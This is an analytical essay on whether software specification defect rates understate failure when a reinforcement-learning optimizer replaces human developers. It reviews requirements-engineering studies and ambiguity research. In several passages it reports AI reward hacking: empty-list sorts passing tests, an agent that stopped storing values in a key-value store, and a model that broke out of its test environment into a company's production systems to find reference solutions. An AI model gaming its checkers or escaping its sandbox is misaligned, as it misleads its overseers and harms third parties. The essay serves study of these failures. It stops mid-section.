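# Do software specification defect rates understate failure when a reinforcement learning optimizer replaces the human developer?

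## The two kinds of reader and the argument about them

A software specification states what a program must do. It may be a set of prose requirements, a contract written into the code, or a suite of tests. Specifications often contain faults of their own, and software engineers have long tried to measure how often. Straub and Zelkowitz, in *On the Nature of Bias and Defects in the Software Specification Process*, examined the change records of a NASA software laboratory and attributed between a sixth and a third of all faults there to specifications, in which they included design documents. A defect rate of this kind is the number of specification defects, or of failures traced to them, per unit counted, which in the NASA study was the recorded fault.

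The programmers in such studies read specifications to build what the authors wanted. Much code now comes from language models that AI companies train by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that scores each attempt and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the score often comes from running tests, which are part of the specification. Whether defect rates measured among human developers understate failure under such training depends on what each kind of reader does with a faulty specification.

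### A sorting function

Suppose a programmer asks a colleague for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and includes some tests. Each test runs the function on a list and checks only that the output is in ascending order, meaning that yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every neighbouring pair in the output y₁, …, yₙ.

The request and the tests together make up the specification. The intent is what the programmer wanted, including what went unsaid. Here, the programmer wanted the output to contain the same numbers as the input, in order. The tests are also the checker, the part of a specification that a machine runs to produce a score.

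The colleague writes a function that returns the input in order, and it passes the checker. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list also passes, because an empty list has no neighbouring pairs to be out of order. A function that always returns 1, 2, 3 passes too. A gap is a behaviour that a specification permits and the intent forbids. An exploit is an attempt that passes the checker and violates the intent.

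Straub and Zelkowitz put the same idea in terms of sets. S is the set of all systems that satisfy a specification, and P is the set of all systems that solve the problem. The gap is S − P, the systems that satisfy the specification without solving the problem. P − S contains good solutions that the specification rules out. If the order-only tests are the specification, S contains every correct sorting function, along with many functions that don't sort.

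The word "sort" already excludes the empty list for anyone who reads the request. The colleague read it and probably never noticed that the tests were weak. The colleague is a cooperative reader, one who tries to deliver the intent and fills gaps from context, custom and questions. Straub and Zelkowitz call what the colleague supplied an implicit requirement, something that people in a field expect of every product and therefore leave unstated. An optimizer is a process that searches for high-scoring behaviour and keeps it, whatever the intent. If only the checker produces the score, the word "sort" doesn't affect what the optimizer keeps.

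The sorting case has happened. GenProg repairs faulty code by simulated evolution. It varies the code, counts how many tests each variant passes, and breeds from the best. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a buggy sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order, and it produced a version that always returned an empty list. The anecdote appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such surprises, which explains that people write test cases "with human coders in mind".

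A language model has since done much the same with a specification in formal logic. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) had off-the-shelf models write programs together with machine-checked proofs that the programs met their specifications. One specification was supposed to describe sorting a list and removing duplicates. It required the result to be in order, and it required a number to be in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. An empty list meets the second requirement because both halves of it are false for every number. A model returned the empty list with a valid proof. This is weaker evidence about optimizers than the GenProg case, because Bursuc and colleagues did no training against the specification and their benchmark generally presents the formula without an English description, which gives a model less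 information about what the specification was meant to require.

Checking that a sorting function's output is in order is easier than checking that it contains the same elements as the input. The programming tutorial *Choosing properties in practice, part 1*, from F# for Fun and Profit, starts with an order-only test and adds a check that the output is as long as the input. This rejects a function that returns an empty list, but not one that repeats the first element, turning 1, 2, 3 into 1, 1, 1. Checking that the output is a permutation of the input, the same elements in some order, rejects both. The tutorial's first version of that check enumerated every permutation and was far too slow (ten elements already have 3,628,800), so the author had to write a special function for it. In the study behind *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015), students had to prove sorting routines correct. Every group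 with a consistent specification could prove that its routine returned some sorted list, but they had the most trouble proving that the list was a permutation of the input.

Sorting has a short and complete definition, but most software does not. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which looks back on GenProg, points out that tests are partial by nature, and that one can always construct a program that passes them but fails the full, unwritten specification.

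Exploits are also called reward hacking or specification gaming, though usage varies. NIST, the US standards agency, applies "reward hacking" to models that converge in training on unintended solutions with a high reward. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for cases where the search selected a program because a gap improved its score. They call an ordinary bug that slips past the tests a "false acceptance". This distinction is hard to maintain when counting, because the usual method is to run held-out tests, which check for the same intent but were not available while the program was being written or trained. Failing these tests shows that a program violates the intent, but not how the violation arose.

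### Tests as a training signal

In verifiable-reward training, a checker scores each attempt without a human rater. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter, write that the model receives a task and a set of possible actions, an automated grader such as a unit test scores what it does, and the scores drive an update that reinforces the successful strategies. Laboratories need an enormous number of these scores, so test suites appeal to them. Software projects already have test suites, which run without supervision and produce a definite result.

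*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that builds checkers from merged GitHub changes. It separates each fix from the tests that came with it and restores the faulty code. The tests qualify as a checker if they fail on the faulty version and pass on the fixed one. Where no tests exist, models can write them. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), which calls unit tests a "reliable and scalable learning signal", describes having models generate candidate tests and keeping the ones that won a majority vote.

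The GitHub pipeline would accept the order-only tests, because they fail on a program that sometimes returns unsorted output and pass on the corrected one. The procedure never tries them on an empty list. The Qwen Team concede that their validation does not guarantee that the tests match the task. They note that the real intent may depend on offline discussions, a project's conventions or its maintainers' expectations, little of which appears in the task description. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how a model trained on such tests can earn the reward while its code remains wrong on inputs the tests do not cover.

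### The argument

The case for thinking that defect rates understate failure under an optimizer has four steps.

1. Researchers measured defect rates where cooperative readers worked from the specifications.
2. Cooperative readers repair many defects before the defects do harm.
3. An optimizer responds only to the score, and so makes no such repairs.
4. The rates therefore understate failure when an optimizer takes the cooperative reader's place.

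In the language of sets, a cooperative reader aims for the overlap of S and P, and an optimizer will settle anywhere in S.

Krentsel and colleagues come closest to making this argument outright. Human developers, they suggest, interpret requirements using knowledge that the documents omit, such as how the organisation works, what the customer has mentioned in passing, and engineering common sense. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, also have broad knowledge, but they cannot be relied on to apply it where the requirements leave something out. They also try candidates orders of magnitude faster than any person, and they learn a little more about what will be accepted from each failed test or error message. The running example is a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. An agent assigned to speed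 one up raised its throughput about sixfold and passed every correctness test, but its version no longer stored the values. Because the benchmark's values were predictable, the new version kept a seed and regenerated them on demand.

Krentsel and colleagues write that a human expert would probably have rejected that design whatever its benchmark score. Their judgment is hard to disagree with, but they do not report giving human engineers the same task. An engineer would very plausibly know better, but that does not mean the engineer would act on that knowledge if a bonus depended on throughput.

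The statement that an optimizer responds only to the score also doesn't specify how the score ranks an exploit against an honest solution. In the sorting example the two tie, because a correct sort and an empty list both pass every test. The outcome then depends on which one the search reaches first, and the empty list is much easier to write. In the key-value store, the exploit scored higher than the honest solutions on the quantity the agent was supposed to improve. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells another case where the exploit scored higher, from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. A trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and it scored on average 20 percent above human players without finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues observe that human players keep a hierarchy of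 goals in mind and know that points come second to winning. More search makes an exploit more likely if it outscores every honest solution, but if it only ties, a search that starts close to an honest solution may never find it.

One of the main replies builds on that last possibility. Language models have learned from human writing what people mean by "sort", so a trained model may also read for intent, and Barber and Denain report that models had become better at not exploiting their graders over the previous year. Another reply is that people also exploit specifications when they are paid for meeting the literal wording, in which case the human rates already include some exploitation. A third, more practical reply is that checkers can be repaired. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) patched exploited environments during training and cut cumulative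 reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%.

### Too few, too mild, or the wrong thing to count

"Understate" can mean several things, and people who make the argument tend to run them together.

The claim may be about frequency, that an optimizer turns a larger share of specifications into failures than developers did. In an invented example, ten of a hundred specifications have a gap, and developers produced a failure from only one of them. A researcher who counts failures would report one per hundred specifications, but an optimizer could produce ten. A researcher who inspects the texts and counts gaps would already have reported ten, and that rate would be too low only if the inspection missed some gaps, which it may well have. Krentsel and colleagues admit that it had not occurred to them to write down that a store must store what clients give it. The frequency claim is therefore strong against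 rates that count failures and weaker, though not empty, against rates that count defects in the text.

Failures could also be more severe, even if there were no more of them. A colleague who wrongly guesses that "sort" meant descending order still delivers all the numbers, and the mistake is easy to fix. Returning an empty list loses them all. A reader who is trying to meet the intent will usually miss it by a little, but nothing keeps an exploit close to it. In July 2026 an OpenAI model, under evaluation on a cybersecurity benchmark, broke out of its test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for the benchmark's reference solutions. Krentsel and colleagues trace this partly to a missing requirement, since the task rewarded obtaining solutions and nobody had stated that they must come from inside the environment. The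 case is hard to compare with an ordinary defect rate, however, because the evaluators had reduced the model's safeguards and the isolation around it had failed, so the specification was only partly to blame.

The most far-reaching version of the argument is that a defect rate measures the wrong quantity, and that no multiplier will turn it into an exploit rate, the share of attempts or of tasks that end in an exploit. Specification defects include ambiguities, contradictions and wrong requirements as well as gaps. A requirement that is too strict counts as a defect, but it causes good solutions to fail and leaves an optimizer nothing to exploit. The order-only tests, on the other hand, are exploitable even though they are precise and consistent, and a reviewer looking for vague wording would find none. An exploit rate also depends on how hard the optimizer searches, so the same test suite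 can have a low rate this year and a high one next year with no change in its number of defects.

If that is right, someone has to count exploits directly. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) proposes something similar, which is to go through a collection of labelled exploits and identify what the task left unspecified in each case and which fault in the checker let the exploit through. Requirements engineers could use the resulting dataset of specification failures, in which an optimizer takes the place of the developer. The dataset would still contain only the gaps that some optimizer had already found.

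## What a specification defect rate counts

Researchers calculate defect rates by inspecting the specification, tracing reported failures back to it, studying the record of changes to it, or asking practitioners what went wrong. Each method usually produces a percentage, and people quote these percentages side by side even though they measure different things.

Three factors separate them. Let d be the share of requirements that contain a defect, u the chance that a reader does not repair a given defect, and t the chance that someone notices the resulting failure and traces it to the specification. The number of traced failures per requirement is then

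F = d × u × t

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a specification has 1,000 requirements and 100 of them are defective (d = 0.10). Developers repair 80 of those as they work and build the other 20 wrongly (u = 0.20). A database lists 10 of those 20 failures with "requirements" as the cause (t = 0.50), so F = 0.01. A perfect inspector of the same document would report d, which is ten times as high.

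F alone does not determine the other numbers. If only 20 requirements were defective and developers repaired none of them, F would still be 0.01. A project with a poor specification and developers who repair its defects can therefore have the same failure database as a project with a better specification and developers who follow it to the letter. Replacing the developers with an optimizer changes u, and perhaps t, but not d. Interpreting a published rate therefore requires knowing how much human repair it already reflects.

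The three factors also have to describe the same defects. Readers may repair nearly every clumsy sentence but hardly any missing requirements. If so, a value of u from a study of wording could not be combined with a value of d from a study of omissions.

### Inspecting the document

In an inspection, a reviewer reads the specification and decides what counts as a defect. The unit is usually a requirement, paragraph or page. An ideal inspection would measure only d, but actual results depend heavily on the inspector.

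In the 1970s, Bell and Thayer studied a graduate class at UCLA for *Software Requirements*. One team of students turned a one-paragraph memo into a 48-page specification for a job-matching system, and another team designed the system from it. The design team filed 20 forms reporting problems. Some forms described two or three, so Bell and Thayer counted 32 problems. Barry Boehm, who taught the class and observed the teams' meetings, estimated more than 50. The same document had 0.4, 0.7 or more than one problem per page, depending on the count, although senior staff at TRW, the defence contractor where Bell and Thayer worked, had thought it better than most. The students also failed to report lists that ended in "etc.", probably because they never designed in enough detail to need the missing items.

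Bell and Thayer then looked at a real project, a missile defence system with a 2,500-page specification. Two major reviews, in 1973 and 1975, covered about 8,248 paragraphs and found 972 distinct problems, or roughly 12 per hundred paragraphs. Reviewers reported only significant problems. Filling in a report took little effort, but "the psychological cost of putting a criticism in written form" kept the minor ones out. The largest category, "incorrect", included requirements that were too strict or that repeated another requirement, so not all of the 972 problems were gaps. The share of problems in the category "unclear" fell from 25.4% in the first review to 9.3% in the second, which Bell and Thayer attributed to experience. The writing may have improved, or the reviewers may have grown used to the project's language.

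Software can also inspect a document by rule, for example by flagging every "weak word" such as "certain" or "appropriate". *Context-Adaptive Requirements Defect Prediction through Human-LLM Collaboration* (Unterbusch and Vogelsang, 2026) reports that most words flagged this way are harmless in context. The paper uses Mercedes-Benz requirements labelled by the company's own testers. The testers objected to a requirement that a car call for help at "certain" crash levels, because nobody had defined the levels. They accepted a requirement that an alarm go to the "appropriate" audio output of the selected occupants, because the selection determines the output.

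Unterbusch and Vogelsang gave 1,266 of these requirements to a small language model, having chosen the sample so that the testers considered exactly half of them defective. The precision and recall they report imply that the model, without any examples, flagged about 1,100. When it could draw on 20 labelled examples with reasons, it flagged about 900. The count fell by nearly a fifth because the judge had learned what people at Mercedes-Benz take for granted, and the requirements themselves had not changed. (The artificial half-and-half sample says nothing about how often the company's requirements are defective.)

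Human inspectors are cooperative readers too. An inspector who shares the author's assumptions can read the intended meaning into a sentence and not notice that it permits something else. Inspection therefore tends to miss the gaps that cooperative readers repair most easily, so even a rate that is meant to measure d may be too low. An inspector who counts defects per written requirement also has nothing to mark as defective when a requirement is missing.

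### Tracing failures back

Root-cause analysis starts from reported failures, and an expert then decides in which phase of the project each one originated. In *Identifying relevant Factors of Requirements Quality* (2024), Frattini studied such reports at Ericsson, where engineers write a specification in ordinary language for each new feature or change before designing it. Ericsson's issue database covers problems from internal development as well as from customers. Frattini took the 100 reports from January 2021 to September 2023 that the company's experts had attributed to requirements work.

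A senior Ericsson engineer reviewed the doubtful cases with Frattini, and they concluded that 21 of the 100 had nothing to do with the quality of the requirements, so the experts had mislabeled about a fifth of them. Frattini did not examine the reports that the experts had blamed on design or coding, so it is unknown how many of those were caused by poor requirements.

Of the 79 problems that remain in the results, 53 concerned completeness, meaning a requirement was missing. Eleven concerned consistency, 8 ambiguity, and 7 correctness, feasibility or relevance. Missing requirements most often led to incorrect behaviour (34 cases) or missing features (13).

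These figures break down the traced failures by type, but they are not a defect rate per requirement. Frattini does not report how many requirements Ericsson wrote in the period, or how many issues it recorded in all. We also cannot tell from the figures why omissions dominate. Missing requirements may be common (a high d), hard for developers to repair because nothing on the page shows what is absent (a high u), or easy to trace because a customer can say which feature is missing (a high t). Likewise, ambiguity's small share could mean that ambiguity is rare, easy for developers to repair, or hard to trace. Frattini observes that the small share agrees with earlier work, including a Dutch case study, in which ambiguity mattered less than people assume.

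Frattini also interviewed eight Ericsson engineers, whose answers bear more directly on u. They said that a requirement was easier to misunderstand if it prescribed a solution instead of describing the problem, but less so for someone who had helped write it. Experience and extra communication could also reduce the impact of other defects. The issue reports contained no information on any of this, since a database of failures doesn't record those that engineers prevented by talking to a colleague.

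Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo separate missing requirements that a product's agreed scope already determines from features that nobody had yet thought of. In one case from the slides, a new program had to behave exactly like an existing one. The agreed scope determined all 37 missing requirements, as well as the requirements behind 63 bugs. Anyone could in principle have found them by examining the old program. Cooperative readers evidently don't always do this, so u is well above zero even for defects with an available answer.

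Assigning a cause to a failure takes judgment. If an online shop accepts an order for minus three books, the analyst can blame the specification for not ruling out negative quantities, the programmer for not rejecting them anyway, or the tester for not trying one. Any of the three could have prevented the failure. An analyst who expects programmers to use common sense will blame the code, and the specification defect will not be counted.

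### Studying the changes

Change records cover defects that someone corrected in the text, whether or not they had caused a failure. The unit counted is the change or the fault behind it. The person who makes the change usually describes it, and researchers classify it later. Straub and Zelkowitz's figure for the NASA laboratory came from such records.

In *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, Langenfeld, Post and Podelski analysed four and a half years of work at Bosch on a voltage converter for hybrid cars. The project kept unusually full defect records, and its rules forbade changing a requirement without a tracking number. The system had around 2,000 requirements by the end, and they found 588 defects. Reviewers caught 509 during requirements reviews, and the other 79 were found in later phases, from design reviews to vehicle tests. The same specification therefore had about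 0.29 known defects per requirement over the whole project, but 0.04 if one counts only those found after review.

Reviewers corrected 509 of the 588 defects. The other 79, about 13%, are defects that reviewers missed and someone later noticed. This 13% is not the share of defects that developers failed to repair, because developers never had to deal with most of the 509, and any defects they fixed without reporting are in neither group.

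The defects in wording come closer to evidence of repair. The Bosch researchers traced 85 defects to phrasing that broke the project's conventions, and all 85 came from the reviews. Langenfeld and colleagues reason that either the reviews found every such defect or the ones they missed did no harm that anyone later detected. They considered most of the defects cosmetic, because users read such requirements as intended, not as written. For example, one requirement said a control unit reached a voltage when it meant the unit's output did, which was unlikely to mislead an engineer. They were more concerned about the 12 defects that were ambiguous. If a requirement asks for an "average" and doesn't specify which samples to use, two engineers can calculate different values that both look plausible. The failure is then real but hard to notice, so a low count may reflect a small t as easily as a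 small u.

The classification is not very reliable. A student and a doctoral student at Bosch sorted the reports. In a check on 16 reports, the raters agreed on 75%, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

A defect rate also counts all defects equally, so it can be low even when one defect takes a very long time to fix. Among the later defects at Bosch, a contradiction between requirements took 29 hours to fix on average, and a requirement that was hard to trace took 4 hours. One contradiction, spread over 16 requirements in different documents, took 86 hours. *Requirements, Agile, and Finding Errors* (2015), a blog post, cites a 1981 study by Basili and Weiss of changes on the A-7 program as evidence that the changes requiring the most effort follow a power law, in which a few account for much of the effort.

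Change records also mix corrections with changes of mind. The Bosch project made about 2,500 changes, many of them to add functions, and the two are hard to tell apart when a customer says "that is what I meant all along." Most projects don't keep such records at all. Bell and Thayer wrote that programmers on a typical project decide about requirements as they see fit and rely on informal conversation to let others know. The defect is then repaired in the code but not in the document, so anyone who later scores an optimizer against that document will be using the uncorrected version.

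### Asking practitioners

Surveys collect memories and opinions. The largest such effort is NaPiRE, a series of international surveys. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016), by Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, reports the 2014/15 round. The organisers invited one representative per company, or per business unit in large firms, and 228 organisations in ten countries completed the questionnaire. Each respondent drew on personal experience to choose the five most critical problems from a list of 21, and marked any that had been a major cause of project failure.

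| Problem | Organisations that chose it | Of these, called it a cause of project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 |
| Communication flaws between team and customer | 93 (41%) | 45 |
| Moving targets | 76 (33%) | 39 |
| Underspecified requirements, too abstract | 76 (33%) | 28 |
| Inconsistent requirements | 44 (19%) | 15 |

The survey counts organisations, so 48% does not mean that requirements are incomplete 48% of the time. A company with three missing requirements adds as much to the total as a company with three thousand. A problem that every company ranked sixth would score zero, and a company adds nothing to the count for a problem that nobody there has recognised. The survey therefore measures none of the three factors. But omissions rank above contradictions in both the survey and the Ericsson study, which used entirely different data, so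 the Ericsson result is harder to dismiss as one company's habit.

The responses are also what one would expect if an incomplete document does less damage while people can still talk to the customer. Only 39% of those who chose incomplete requirements blamed them for a project's failure, compared with 48% of those who chose communication flaws with the customer. Because the survey was anonymous, Méndez Fernández and colleagues could not check these judgments against what had happened.

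### The popular statistics

Two other figures circulate far more widely than any of these. One comes from the Standish Group, a consultancy that surveyed 365 IT executives about 8,380 applications in 1994. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (Burkin, 2023) summarizes the results and the criticisms of them. Only 16.2% of projects counted as successful, and those in trouble cost on average 189% of the original estimate. Executives often blamed incomplete requirements and a lack of user involvement. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold later found that the overrun was far higher than in other studies of the period, and thought that the way Standish chose and questioned respondents probably over-represented problem projects. Eveleens and Verhoef objected that Standish had defined success as keeping to the initial estimates, so a good project with a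 bad forecast would not count as successful. Even with perfect data, nobody could derive the rate of defective requirements from the Standish figures, because they describe whole projects.

The other is the claim that 56% of all software defects originate in requirements. QRA Corp, which sells requirements tools, repeats it and credits a study by the consultant James Martin. Laurent Bossavit's book on software folklore, *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, has a chapter titled "For some value of 56", which includes the heading "Sample size of one". In the book's *Prelude*, Bossavit describes how such numbers come to be accepted as fact. Recent papers cite older papers that turn out to contain no data or to support only a weaker version of the claim, and few readers trace the citations back to the original source.

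Better-documented figures are lower than 56 percent. Bell and Thayer cite a study of large systems in which up to 12 percent of the errors in the code came from requirements and stayed hidden until testing. Straub and Zelkowitz's upper figure of a third includes faults in design documents. The three percentages are shares of different sets of faults, so they don't strictly contradict one another, but 56 percent means little unless we know which faults were counted.

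The unit can change within a single document. Deloitte's *Your bad requirements are costing you money* quotes a defence software journal that attributes up to 64% of total defect *costs* to errors in requirements and design. The accompanying chart presents the same 64% as the share of software *defects* that originate there.

Even an accurate percentage of this kind would be a poor measure of specification quality, because its denominator is all defects. If programmers make fewer coding errors, the share of defects that comes from requirements rises even though the specifications haven't changed.

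### Rules without measured effects

Counting defects assumes that they do harm, and requirements researchers have criticised their own field for rarely checking this. In *Requirements Quality Research* (2023), Frattini, Montgomery and colleagues examined 57 publications that propose or use rules for good requirements, such as avoiding the passive voice or keeping sentences short. Seventeen mention no effect on later work, 19 only hypothesise one, 10 take one from another publication, and 11 infer one from their own evidence. Nine of the 57 discuss the cost of a bad requirement, but none measured it.

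An inspection that applies such rules measures the share of sentences that break a rule, but for most rules nobody knows how many of those sentences would mislead a developer. The inspection can therefore overstate d by counting harmless sentences, and understate it by missing precise, well-written requirements that leave a gap. These errors may not cancel out, and only the missed gaps give an optimizer something to exploit.

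Frattini and colleagues argue that researchers should instead estimate how a property of a requirement affects a specific activity in a specific setting. In their invented example, a feature request doesn't say who will use the feature. The customer meant the receptionist, but the developer assumes the patient. They suppose that such an omission makes the request ambiguous 64% of the time, and that this figure would depend on the organisation. If the work is split between distant offices, the mistake is likely to end up in the product, but in a small company where everyone shares a room, the developer would probably find out in conversation who the user is.

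## How developers repair a faulty specification

A developer can repair a specification by asking, for example by finding out in conversation that the user of a new feature is the receptionist. Most repairs take less effort because the developer already knows the answer, assumes the author meant something sensible, or picks the obvious reading without noticing another. Each of these lowers u, the chance that a reader leaves a given defect unrepaired. The evidence that these repairs work is much stronger for ambiguous requirements than for missing ones.

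### Shared knowledge, good sense and questions

In requirements engineering, tacit knowledge is what a customer knows but, for whatever reason, does not pass on. To study how it emerges, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi staged 34 interviews for *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2016). Software engineers and experts in fields such as art history and agronomy played customers with an idea for a new system, and an analyst tried to find out what they wanted.

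In their account, the analyst first interprets a statement, then checks that interpretation against everything else in mind: the other requirements, the goals behind them, how the customer's field works, and a rough design of the system. If the interpretation contradicts any of this, the analyst asks a question. Otherwise the analyst accepts it, whether or not it is what the customer meant.

Developers resolve many ambiguities without noticing them, by checking the specification against their background knowledge. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) give an example in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*: "The product shall show the weather for the next 24 hours." The grammar allows a device that shows the current weather continuously for a day, but anyone who has seen a weather forecast will build one that shows a forecast for the next 24 hours.

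The philosopher Paul Grice's "Logic and Conversation" (1975) gives the classic account of why such inferences work. Grice proposed that people in conversation follow a cooperative principle, in which each contributes what the purpose of the conversation requires and expects the other to do the same. Speakers give as much information as is needed and no more, say what they have reason to believe, keep to the point, and try to be clear. A listener who assumes this can work out much that the speaker never said. If a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner, the driver concludes that the garage is probably open, because the remark would otherwise be pointless.

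Grice's principle explains how a programmer asked to sort a list of numbers knows what the author of the request meant. The author would have said so if some of the numbers could disappear, and presumably has a use for the result that an empty list would not serve. The principle doesn't guarantee that the programmer will deliver what the author meant, which matters when people are paid for meeting the letter of a specification.

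Asking the customer takes more effort than any other repair, but it can fix more than the phrase that prompted the question. The analyst in the staged interviews marked 232 statements as ambiguous, about seven per interview. Ferrari and colleagues found that raising an ambiguity often led the customer to disclose something else that had seemed too obvious to mention. They present this as a view formed from experience, not the result of a rigorous experiment. Ferrari, who had previously worked on detecting ambiguity, was the analyst and may have interrupted customers more than most analysts would.

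### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Requirements researchers call an ambiguity innocuous if all readers resolve it in the same way, and nocuous if they resolve it differently. For example, a customer and a developer may both approve the requirement "convert the 24 bit image to an 8 bit image, then display it", but the developer may then display the 8-bit image when the customer wanted to see the 24-bit one.

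*A Methodology for Automatic Identification of Nocuous Ambiguity* (Yang, de Roeck and colleagues, 2010) tells the two kinds apart by asking panels of computing professionals how they read ambiguous phrases. The certainty of a reading is the share of judges who choose it. An ambiguity is innocuous at a threshold τ if one reading has a certainty above τ, and nocuous otherwise. Of 17 judges who saw the phrase "security and privacy requirements", 12 thought "requirements" belonged to both nouns, one thought it belonged only to "privacy", and four called the phrase ambiguous. The leading reading has a certainty of 71%, so the phrase is innocuous at a threshold of 0.7 and nocuous at 0.8.

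The threshold makes a very large difference. Yang and colleagues also collected 200 passages from requirements documents in which a pronoun could refer to more than one thing, and had at least 13 people judge each one. Their results imply the following split.

| Threshold τ | Innocuous passages | Nocuous passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 181 | 19 |
| 0.7 | 137 | 63 |
| 0.9 | 77 | 123 |
| 1.0 (all judges agree) | 41 | 159 |

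The same 200 passages are therefore about 10% or about 80% harmful, depending on how much disagreement one tolerates. The panels may well exaggerate the problem, because the judges saw only a sentence or two from each document, and a project team has far more context. Judges also sometimes disagree when both readings mean the same thing. In a case from *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (Yang, de Roeck and colleagues, 2011), 14 judges split evenly between "the CCSDS parameters" and "these parameters", which referred to the same parameters. But a panel measures agreement, not correctness, so an ambiguity counts as innocuous if all the judges make the same wrong assumption.

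Yang and colleagues treat ambiguity as a property of a text and its readers together. A sentence may be harmless among customers, analysts and programmers who know the same field, but harmful when it reaches someone translating the user manual. The number of harmful ambiguities can therefore change when the readers change, even if the document stays the same.

### A cancelled project

*Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (de Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010) describes a failed project. Eighty people worked more than 40,000 hours, about 21 person-years, on a complex data-processing system originally estimated to take 10,000 hours. The project was cancelled in May 2009 after an independent test team found over 100 blocking problems. The contractor was convinced that ambiguous requirements had caused many of them.

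De Bruijn and Dekkers first measured how ambiguous the document was, using a sample of 102 of its 279 requirements. Three professionals unfamiliar with the project each wrote down their interpretation of each sampled requirement, then compared answers. They agreed on 36 requirements, had two interpretations of 41, and had three of the other 25, so the panel found 66 of the 102 ambiguous. Two reviewers using a linguistic checklist found 82 ambiguous. A parser, which lists the grammatical structures a sentence allows, found more than one structure in 94.

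The test team had reported 256 issues, of which 109 were blocking or urgent and concerned more than the documentation. De Bruijn and Dekkers analysed 40 of the 109. They already suspected that five of these stemmed from ambiguity, and they chose the other 35 at random.

| Cause | Issues |
|---|---|
| Incorrect implementation | 27 |
| Missing requirement | 5 |
| Feature present, but testers did not find it | 3 |
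| Not reproducible | 3 |
| Ambiguous requirement | 1 |
| Request for a new feature | 1 |

The only ambiguous requirement was that batch jobs finish "within a reasonable time frame". Making them faster took about 550 hours, roughly 2% of the project's overrun.

The share of ambiguous requirements (66 of 102) can't be compared directly with the share of serious issues caused by ambiguity (1 of 40) to show how much the developers repaired, because the two figures count different things. If both samples were typical, about 180 of the 279 requirements were ambiguous and about three of the 109 serious issues came from ambiguity. That is roughly one or two serious issues for every hundred ambiguous requirements.

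Even this figure corresponds to u × t rather than u, because it includes only the misreadings that testers noticed. The testers worked from the same document as the developers, so if both teams misread a sentence in the same way, nobody filed an issue.

The definition of an ambiguity-related issue was also strict. The software had to satisfy one valid reading of the requirement, and the testers had to reject it because of another. Objections to a design choice that the requirement left open did not count, and the dispute had to be one that clearer wording could have prevented. In one case, the testers complained that they could not control the application from the keyboard. The requirement asked for keyboard control without naming any keys, and the developers had provided some. De Bruijn and Dekkers recorded this as a feature the testers had failed to find, though another analyst might have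 blamed the wording.

Still, the contractor's explanation for the failure is weak. The developers knew from the start that the document was unclear, and they spent 180 hours going through it with the customer in workshops, or nearly 40 minutes per requirement. De Bruijn and Dekkers speculate that the document's obvious faults helped, because readers who distrust a specification ask about it. They would expect ambiguity to do more damage in a specification that looks well written.

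### The search for an expensive ambiguity

Evidence from more successful projects supports the same conclusion. Philippo and colleagues (2013) studied a project with 205 requirements and traced only 3 of 100 defects to ambiguity, all of which took little effort to fix. They also compared 40 industrial projects and found no correlation between the ambiguity of a project's requirements and its success. We would expect this result if teams repair most ambiguities, but many other factors affect a project's success and could easily hide a modest effect of ambiguity.

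Ribeiro (2016), in *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*, noted that both studies analysed random samples of defects, which can miss a rare ambiguity that does enormous damage. Ribeiro therefore looked for the ambiguities most likely to survive review, those that readers resolve without realising they have made a choice. These "persistent ambiguities", as the thesis calls them, tend to involve small words such as "this", which can refer to a noun or to the whole preceding idea, and "all", which can mean each item separately or the items as a group.

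Ribeiro went through three complete specifications from one company, 277 pages in total. Reviewers had already inspected all three several times. Words of this kind occurred 3,015 times, but only 18 were ambiguous in context, an average of one per 15.38 pages. The rate ranged from one per 3.33 pages in the first document to one per 56 in the second.

Ribeiro then ranked the ambiguities by the damage they might cause and discussed the worst with each project's chief requirements engineer. One ambiguity was the word "this", which had two readings that required different data structures. The engineer had never noticed the ambiguity, but the whole team had read the word the same way. The other engineers gave similar answers, and none of the ambiguities they discussed had caused expensive damage.

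The engineers had time to discuss only 4 of the 18, and they answered from memory. *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications* (Ribeiro and Berry, 2020), the journal version of the work, concludes that a serious requirements process is enough to make everyone involved resolve all ambiguities the same way. Four cases from a company with a reputation for thorough requirements work are too few to establish that. They are still some evidence for it, because Ribeiro was trying to overturn the earlier results and had picked the cases most likely to do so.

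### Silent misreading

The obvious reading of a requirement is sometimes wrong, and a reader who sees no alternative has no reason to ask. Kamsties and colleagues repeat an example from Parnas, Asmis and Madey in which pumps must shut off if the water level in a tank "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level varies continually, so the requirement could refer to the mean level over the four seconds, the median, the root mean square (a kind of average that gives more weight to high values), or the minimum.

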